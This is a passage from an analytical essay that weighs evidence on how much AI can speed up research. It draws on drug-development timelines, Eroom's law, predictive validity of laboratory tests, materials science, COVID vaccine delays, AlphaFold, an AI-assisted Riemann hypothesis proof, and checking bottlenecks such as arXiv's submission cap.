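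Self-reports can show how scientists use AI, whether they find it helpful and where they feel stuck. They are much weaker evidence of how much faster research has become, because nobody can observe the same week without AI. The company that runs the survey also sells AI, and it recruited respondents through online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users. Even if the seven-hour figure is accurate, saving that much labor doesn't necessarily shorten a project.

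Expectations are even weaker evidence. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of academic scientists who use ChatGPT, reports that 98% of survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that the survey had 250 respondents, who imagined a discovery that would take ten years without AI. The study's usage data are more informative, because they show that reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Most of this use therefore falls outside the work that a closed loop does.

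### From the laboratory to an approved drug

None of the surveys covers what happens to a result after publication, but the benefits Amodei predicts depend on treatments reaching patients. Drug discovery, from the first research to a candidate ready for preclinical testing, usually takes at least five to six years. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a company that used AI to do this in 18 months for a drug against pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. That is more than three times as fast, although it compares one successful project with the industry's usual time.

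Trials in people come later. Phase 1 tests safety in a few dozen volunteers, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients, and phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. These phases take about one, two and three years respectively, and regulatory review takes about another year, but the times vary a lot between diseases.

A drug takes 12.5 years if discovery takes five and a half years and trials and review take seven. Cutting discovery to 18 months would reduce the total to 8.5 years, a 1.5-fold speedup. Instantaneous discovery would reduce it to seven years, a 1.8-fold speedup. A self-driving laboratory covers only part of the discovery stage, so it would contribute less.

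AI could help more by choosing drugs that are more likely to succeed. Roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. If better choices raised the success rate from one in ten to one in five, companies would need half as many trials for each approved drug, even if each trial took as long as before. Current acceleration factors are of little use in predicting whether this will happen, because many drugs that meet their laboratory targets fail in patients.

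### Twenty years for a new material

Self-driving laboratories have their best results in materials science, where people often say that a new material takes 20 years to reach the market. The Institute for Progress' *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025), for example, gives "on average 20 years from lab to deployment".

Earlier versions of the figure are less definite, and 20 years was the top of a range before it became an average. The white paper for the Materials Genome Initiative, a US government program started in 2011 to speed up materials development, gave a range of about 10 to 20 years from initial research to first use. The White House's *Materials Genome Initiative* page said that it "can take 20 years" for a material to go from discovery to store shelves.

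The figure predates the program. The National Academies' *Setting the Scene* puts the time from a material's invention to its widespread adoption at 15 to 20 years, compared with 2 to 5 for a consumer product. The earliest version in this group is *Bringing New Materials to Market* (1995), a *Technology Review* article by the materials engineer Thomas Eagar. In a 2016 lecture, Eagar summarized its claim as large-scale production coming 20 years after a material's discovery. Later writers may have taken the number from this article or from common experience in the industry.

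The figure therefore seems to be a rule of thumb rather than the average of a measured sample. Its versions also use different endpoints, including first use, large-scale production and widespread adoption. All of them describe only materials that succeeded, since failed materials never reach these endpoints.

For an individual material, the estimated time to adoption depends heavily on the endpoint chosen. Carbon fiber dates from the mid-1960s, and according to McKinsey it took more than 20 years to find appreciable use in commercial aircraft structures and more than 30 to become the main structural material of an airliner, the Boeing 787. Sporting goods makers and the military used it in the meantime, so an estimate for carbon fiber could reasonably be much shorter or longer than 20 years. Lithium-ion batteries fit the rule better. The White House dates the first proposal to the mid-1970s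 and broad adoption to the late 1990s.

Much of this time goes into scale-up and qualification. Scale-up means making tons of a material with the same properties as the first few grams, and qualification means proving to a buyer or a regulator that it meets the requirements for a particular use. Works in Progress' *Getting materials out of the lab* notes that each step toward mass production needs different skills and resources, and that incentives that make sense for one step can stall the whole process. For an aircraft part, engineers have to know how the material behaves after years of vibration, heat and moisture. They may also have to wait for a manufacturer to design a new aircraft.

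If the laboratory search takes three of the 20 years, making it six times faster saves two and a half years and makes the whole process 1.14 times as fast. A closed loop could save more if its objective included properties that matter later, such as the cost of ingredients or resistance to moisture. It might then find a slightly worse material that is much easier to manufacture.

Long delays can also cause further delays by discouraging investors. Eagar and the National Academies both connect slow materials development with a lack of venture capital. An investor who wants 20% a year needs about $2.50 back for each dollar after five years but about $38 after 20. Shortening the early research by a few years could therefore attract money that speeds up the later stages, a gain that Amdahl's law leaves out. However, if the wait falls only from 20 years to 18, the investor still needs about $27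 back for each dollar.

### Which delays could have been shorter

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known case of people removing years of delay without changing human biology. Moderna's timeline is particularly clear. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on about January 11, 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design within two days.

| Step | Days |
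|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 2 |
| Making the first doses and preparing the first trial | 63 |
| From the first volunteer to the start of the large trial | 133 |
| From the start of the large trial to the application | 126 |
| Regulatory review | 18 |
| Total | 342 |

The nine months that Amodei mentions match the period from the first volunteer in March to emergency authorization in December. Full US approval came only in January 2022. Designing the vaccine took two days, so even an instantaneous design would have shortened the 342-day total by less than 1%. That total also leaves out the years of earlier research on mRNA and other coronaviruses that the two-day design depended on.

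Other vaccines have typically taken about ten years to develop, which would make this one roughly ten times as fast. It would be about four times as fast as the previous record, which was about four years for the mumps vaccine.

Most of the time savings came from money and organization. A company normally waits for the results of one phase before it pays for the next, and it builds up large-scale production when it is fairly sure the product works. In 2020, the US government paid for much of the development and bought doses in advance, so Moderna could prepare the large trial while earlier ones were still running, and factories made vaccine that they would have thrown away if the trial had failed. The regulator also took 18 days for a review that often takes ten months.

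Some of the waiting was unavoidable for this vaccine. Volunteers received their second dose 28 days after the first, and the main analysis counted only infections that began at least two weeks after the second dose. More money could not have produced a result from any volunteer in under 42 days. A one-dose vaccine could have had a shorter minimum.

The regulator also required about two months of safety data after the second dose for at least half of the volunteers. Officials could have chosen a shorter period, but the rule largely reflected a biological delay, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. Dropping the rule would have saved time only by leaving people less certain that the vaccine was safe.

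Spending more to recruit volunteers can shorten a trial's wait for infections, up to a point. Suppose a trial needs 150 infections among 15,000 people who receive a placebo. If 1% of them catch the disease in two months, the trial takes two months. If the disease were ten times rarer, the trial would take 20 months, or two months with ten times as many volunteers. More volunteers help much less with a disease that develops slowly, such as Alzheimer's.

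Delays in ordinary research can be sorted in the same way. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average waits for ethical approval of between 50 and 138 days, from a study in which 66 European review boards considered the same protocol. Since the protocol was the same, the differences must come mostly from how the boards and national rules work. The 17 weeks of peer review are also mostly removable, because reviewers spend so few hours on it, but the three months that one of the eight researchers waited to see the effect of a treatment are not.

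It is much easier to remove such delays for one urgent project than for all of them. US regulators approve about 50 new drugs in a typical year, and they can move one to the front of the queue but not all 50. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates, regulators would need roughly ten times their present capacity to keep review times from growing, and hospitals would have to find patients for ten times as many trials.

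## Past and present cases of one research stage becoming much faster

Between 1950 and 2010, several stages of drug discovery became ten to a billion times faster or cheaper, yet the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell. This makes the drug industry a good historical test of how a large speedup in one stage affects final results.

Two of the improvements closely resemble today's automated laboratories. Combinatorial chemistry joins chemical building blocks in every possible combination, so 100 choices at each of three positions give a million molecules. In high-throughput screening, robots test large collections of molecules, often against a single protein involved in a disease. Unlike a closed loop, an ordinary screen tests every molecule in the collection.

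Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, quote estimates of how much these and other stages improved.

| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules made per chemist per year | About 800 times more | 1980s and 1990s |
| Cost of screening a collection against a protein | 10 times lower | Mid-1990s to 2012 |
| Labor to work out a protein's structure with X-rays | At least 1,000 times less | 50 years to 2012 |
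| Speed of DNA sequencing | Over a billion times faster | 1970s to 2012 |
| New US drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation | About 100 times fewer | 1950 to 2010 |

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues named the fall in new drugs per dollar "Eroom's law". "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the rule that computer chips improve exponentially. New drugs per dollar halved about every nine years, or fell by a factor of about 100 over 60 years. Companies spent far more on each drug, but the number of new drugs didn't fall. According to Scannell's *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, US regulators approved 20 to 30 a year until around 2010 and have approved roughly twice as many since.

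A time lag can't explain much of this. A drug usually takes more than ten years to get from the laboratory to approval, so molecules chemists made in the early 1990s had time to reach patients before 2010.

If making and screening molecules accounted for only a small share of a drug's cost, Amdahl's law explains why an 800-fold gain there might hardly lower the total. But speeding up one stage doesn't by itself make the rest more expensive, so something else must have become much harder to produce a hundredfold fall.

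Scannell emphasizes the role of cheap generic drugs, which now fill over 90% of American prescriptions. A new drug for high blood pressure has to compete with good, cheap ones, so companies have moved toward diseases like advanced Alzheimer's, where research has mostly failed. Doctors in the 1950s and 1960s also tried new compounds on patients so freely that it would horrify people today, and this may have been a very productive way to find drugs.

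Both changes would have raised costs even if screening had never improved. Faster screening may still have helped, since nobody knows how far productivity would have fallen without it. But the history does show that overall productivity can fall even when a few early stages improve enormously.

### When a better test beats a bigger search

Scannell and Bosley offer another explanation, which applies directly to self-driving laboratories. A laboratory test's predictive validity, $\rho$, is the correlation between candidate drugs' scores on the test and the results those drugs would have in patients. At $\rho = 1$ the test ranks candidates exactly as trials in patients would, and at $\rho = 0$ it gives no information.

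In a simple version of their model, both quantities follow bell curves and a company develops whichever of $N$ candidates scores highest on the test. The expected result in patients, in standard deviations above the average candidate, is then

$$\rho \times m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the average best test score among $N$ candidates. It grows very slowly, from 3.2 for a thousand candidates to 3.9 for ten thousand and 4.4 for a hundred thousand. Suppose that 1% of all candidates would work well enough in patients. The table gives the approximate chance that the top scorer is one of them.

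| Candidates tested | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.4$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 13% | 21% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 20% | 32% | 49% |
| 100,000 | 7% | 27% | 44% | 65% |

Raising $\rho$ from 0.4 to 0.5 helps about as much as testing ten times as many candidates. With a poor test, even testing a hundred times as many helps little. Scannell and Bosley get similar results over much of the range they examined, and in some cases a change of 0.1 in $\rho$ offsets a hundredfold change in the number tested. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to notice.

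A small loss of validity can also cancel a large gain in speed. If a company tests ten times as many candidates but $\rho$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, its chance of success drops from 21% to 20%. Scannell and Bosley think something like this happened across the industry. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so they led to good drugs, which are now cheap generics. Companies then had little reason to keep using those tests. Most of the tests still in use are for diseases that lack good treatments, and the treatments are lacking partly because the tests are poor.

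This explanation is plausible, but Scannell and Bosley present it as a hypothesis. Measuring $\rho$ properly would require giving patients many drug candidates, including bad ones, which nobody can do. In the model, a modest fall in validity is enough to cancel the gains from screening, and the history is consistent with that.

An acceleration factor doesn't measure $\rho$, because its target is a score on the laboratory's own measurement. Suppose 1,000 tests chosen by an algorithm are as informative as 6,000 in an ordinary screen. At $\rho = 0.4$, this larger effective search raises the chance of success from 13% to about 18%. The laboratory could instead keep the effective search size the same and spend the savings on a test that costs six times as much. If the better test has a $\rho$ of 0.5, the chance rises to 21%. A sixfold gain may therefore be more useful for paying for realistic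 tests, such as tests on human tissue, than for searching faster.

### AI-designed drugs in the same trials

Companies now use AI mostly in the stages that screening and combinatorial chemistry sped up earlier. The number of drugs in development worldwide rose about fourfold, from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*. Yearly US approvals roughly doubled over the same period. The number in development fell by 3.9% in 2026, partly because of a change in how the data were collected.

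Accounts of recent pharmaceutical productivity seem to conflict. Scannell describes a modest improvement after 2010, whereas Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* reports that Eroom's law has continued steadily. *The Pharmaceutical Productivity Gap* (2024), a review covering the 200 largest companies and more than 80,000 trials, finds that efficiency has recently stabilized, at a cost of over $3.5 billion per new drug, but sees no sustained recovery. Deloitte reports that the cost of bringing a late-stage drug to market rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. The long decline in productivity has probably slowed or stopped, but productivity is still far below its 1950 level.

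Trial results are a more direct test of AI's effect. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programs at small companies succeeded in phase 1, a substantially higher rate than for similar programs without AI. In phase 2 the two groups did about equally well. If the usual phase 1 success rate were 50%, and success rates in later phases were the same with and without AI, AI would produce 1.5 times as many approved drugs for each candidate that enters trials. However, the AI-enabled group is small, and too few of its drugs have finished phase 3 to compare success rates in that phase.

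Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, so AI may so far have improved predictions of side effects more than predictions of whether a drug works. This would make sense, because most of these programs use AI to design a molecule for a target that biologists already knew. A review quoted in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" and attributes this to the phase 2 bottleneck that conventional drugs also face. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) expects a growing number of AI-generated candidates to cause a backlog in phase 2.

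None of this has made drug development faster yet. Roland reports that development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, because trials took longer to enroll patients and companies waited longer between trials. But it is early, since 2026 is the first year in which a meaningful number of AI-designed drugs reach phase 3 (Santoro, 2026).

AI could help much more if it predicted the results of trials. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026) describes a start-up that simulated a trial of a muscular dystrophy drug and predicted little benefit, two months before the real trial failed. Five of the company's six predictions were correct, but this is weak evidence because someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 11% of the time. If such predictions remain accurate over a hundred trials, they would raise $\rho$ directly, and companies could avoid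 many of the failures that account for most of the cost of a new drug.

### Cheap sequencing and research that nobody had planned

In 2001, sequencing one human genome cost roughly $100 million, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. By the early 2020s it cost less than $1,000.

If a geneticist in the 1990s spent a tenth of each project on sequencing, then by Amdahl's law, instant sequencing would have made those projects about 1.1 times as fast. That figure would have greatly understated the effect on genetics, because it leaves out projects that were too expensive to attempt. Sequencing a thousand people would have cost $100 billion at the 2001 price, but costs $1 million at $1,000 each.

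Biologists now read the DNA of single tumor cells, of Neanderthals and of bacteria that they can't grow in a laboratory. Doctors can test for some chromosomal disorders in a fetus using a sample of the mother's blood. Moderna's two-day vaccine design also relied on a published genome. An estimate based on the old list of projects leaves out these uses. A very cheap closed loop could similarly make practical some kinds of chemistry that nobody would attempt today.

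The effect on new drugs took much longer and is harder to see. Scientists sequenced the first complete DNA genome, that of a small virus, in 1977, but drug approvals didn't pick up until more than 30 years later. Scannell thinks genetics contributed to that rise. If patients share the same faulty gene, researchers can build a laboratory test around that fault, and the test will probably predict those patients' results fairly well. In the model's terms, sequencing raised $\rho$ for some rare diseases.

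Competition from generics also helps explain the rise in approvals, because it pushes companies toward rare diseases. The average new drug now has fewer eligible patients, so doubling approvals less than doubles the benefit. Scannell reports that genetic methods have been much less useful for common diseases, in which many genes each play a small part.

### AlphaFold and a wait that turned out to be avoidable

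To find a protein's structure with X-rays, researchers have to purify and crystallize the protein. This can take weeks or months, and some proteins never crystallize. In 2015, a reasonable list of biology's irreducible delays would have included crystal growth.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, often in minutes. When Google DeepMind expanded its public database to over 200 million predictions in 2022, experimenters had determined roughly 200,000 structures in about 50 years. The gain in knowledge was less than a thousandfold, because many of the predictions concern similar proteins and some parts of them are unreliable. Researchers still do experiments to confirm details that matter. But a prediction is good enough for many purposes, and researchers can then skip the whole experimental stage, including its waiting time.

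A speedup ceiling based on the old stages would have been too low here. But AlphaFold had advantages that aren't available for many other problems. Its developers could train it on structures that experimenters had already collected in a shared format, and could test it on unpublished structures in a regular contest. Self-driving laboratories might create similar collections for other properties if they record failures as carefully as successes, though acceleration factors wouldn't measure that benefit.

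AlphaFold's effect on medicine is still unknown, because the developers released it in 2021 and most drugs take longer than that to develop. The earlier history of protein structures is not very encouraging, since new drugs per dollar kept falling as structures became easier to determine. The labor needed to work out a structure with X-rays had already fallen at least a thousandfold by 2012, and the number of known structures had risen 300-fold in 25 years. Knowing a protein's shape helps a chemist design a molecule that blocks it, but doesn't reveal whether blocking it will help a patient.

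Agrawal and colleagues describe AlphaFold as a strong aid to design and say that AI helps in subtler ways with choosing questions. In March 2026 they assumed that scientific judgment would remain hard for AI for about ten years. Part of that assumption has since faced a hard test in mathematics.

### Mathematics without a laboratory

Pure mathematics involves no experiments, cell cultures or patients, so AI can in principle speed up nearly all of the work. The most famous open problem was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. On August 12, 2026, Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that Claude had failed to prove it but had made significant progress on a related problem. One hundred days later, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had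 found with Claude.

Few people expected this so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. After OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium problems, in September, forecasters with good track records put the chance of AI or anyone else solving another by the end of the year at 10%.

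The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a separate 900-page draft proof without AI, which mathematicians have had for months and are still working through. Masullo hadn't finished writing it, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it shows how much time automatic checking can save.

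A proof can be checked without anyone understanding it. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). At five minutes a page, reading it would take more than ten working years. On November 24, Williams wrote that the proof was still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contained new ideas that mathematicians could use elsewhere.

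A version of 76,000 lines appeared the next day, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that it also passes the checks. It is more than 200 times shorter than the earlier one, so making the proof understandable may go quickly too, though at 50 lines a page it would still fill about 1,500 pages.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Tao, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can solve major problems but argues that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. This is close to Scannell and Bosley's point about laboratory tests. Solving a famous problem used to require new understanding. If AI weakens that connection, ten times as many theorems could bring much less than ten times as much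 understanding. They could also bring more, if AI gets good at explaining its proofs.

Results in theoretical physics are similar, though the problems are smaller. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations, a typical one of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each, and exposed errors in some of the human solutions.

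For calculations like these, the thinking stage now takes very little time. But someone had already decided that each question was worth asking and made sure it had a definite answer, and an automatic grader checked only the final answers. *PHYRD* (2026) comes closer to open-ended research. It includes 43 problems that change the conditions of a published theory and require a new derivation, along with 63 that require known results. The remaining failures involve missing arguments and the structure of the theory, as well as algebra.

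### What this implies for forming hypotheses

These results make it much less plausible that a lack of ideas will always be a bottleneck. Proving the Riemann hypothesis took long chains of new reasoning that people had failed to find for 167 years. Nearly all of the biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed doubted that AI could speed up this stage 100-fold. They may be right about biology, but similar doubts about mathematics now look mistaken. Amodei's premise that AI can supply insight looks stronger than it did when he wrote his essay.

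Finding a proof differs from finding a hypothesis in biology in two ways, though. Riemann had already supplied the statement to prove, while a biologist first has to guess which of many possible mechanisms is worth testing. An AI system working on a proof can also check whether a step is valid, and try again if it isn't, with much less effort than it takes to test a biological hypothesis.

Suppose that one idea in a thousand is right. If a computer can check each idea in a minute, checking all of them takes less than 17 hours. If each idea needs a three-month experiment, testing them one after another takes 250 years. A thousand laboratories could do it in three months, but nobody can devote that many to one question. In biology, AI therefore has to make far better guesses before it gets any feedback, and mathematics provides little evidence of how well it can do this.

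Self-driving laboratories could relieve this bottleneck, but only for hypotheses that their robots can test. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge describes what he saw as "one dawn across science". He may be right, but he is extrapolating from mathematics, the field where results are easiest to check.

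### Checking as the slow stage

Most research papers don't come with a proof that a computer can check. On October 1, 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance.

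The preprint server's moderators only screen papers for basic suitability, which is much quicker than peer review. If this stage can't keep up, slower stages probably have more difficulty. The cap on submissions per author also doesn't make checking faster. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that submissions rose to 42,152 in October. The cap presumably didn't prevent this because most people never submitted more than two papers a month.

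The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, argue that publishing more papers can hold science back. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but the available measures suggest that progress stayed constant or slowed. When there are more papers than scientists can read, they concentrate on work that is already well known, and unusual ideas are less likely to be noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor compare using AI to speed up production to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

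They also worry about errors. Reviewers have found mistakes in how over 600 papers across 30 fields used machine learning. Another group reviewed more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID with AI and found that none had produced a clinically useful tool. Researchers who build on such papers waste their time. Even accurate predictions can do harm by leading scientists to keep a wrong theory. For example, astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth kept adding small corrections to their model, and it predicted the planets' positions very well.

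The growth in papers makes the evidence that science has slowed look stronger than it is. One measure uses citations to decide whether a paper is disruptive, but it doesn't count AlphaFold as disruptive. The share of Nobel-winning discoveries less than 20 years old fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015, but this could also mean that prize committees now take longer to recognize good work. Constant progress despite 500 times as many papers may mean that discoveries have become harder. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this because new fields with easy problems keep opening up.

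Narayanan and Kapoor's warning seems most convincing for fields where people still have to check results by hand, as in the long dispute over what the A-Lab had made. Lean has removed much of this problem in mathematics, and they agree that error-finding AI tools could help in other fields. For a forecast, the speed of checking matters as much as the speed of discovery, but far fewer people have measured it.

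### The missing field experiment

The most useful evidence would come from randomly assigning AI to working laboratories and tracking their work through to finished products. Large studies of publications can't replace such a trial. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) analyzed more than five million papers. Those that combined AI with supercomputing had a 16% chance of introducing a term that later papers reused, compared with about 5% for papers that used neither. But a new term isn't the same as a discovery, and, as Bianchini and colleagues acknowledge, better-funded and more capable groups may adopt these tools first.

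In late 2024, a paper by an MIT doctoral student seemed to fill the gap. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described an American company that had given 1,018 scientists, in random order, an AI tool for designing materials. Those with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more new product prototypes. The results spread quickly because the debate needed a study of this kind.

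In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. If a real experiment has a small sample or a poor baseline, readers can discount the result and still learn something. When nobody can vouch that the data describe real events, readers can't use the 44% figure, even as a rough upper limit.

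These figures are not evidence for the skeptics' view or the optimists'. That holds even though someone who believes in bottlenecks would expect the gain to shrink as it does, from 44% in materials to 17% in products.
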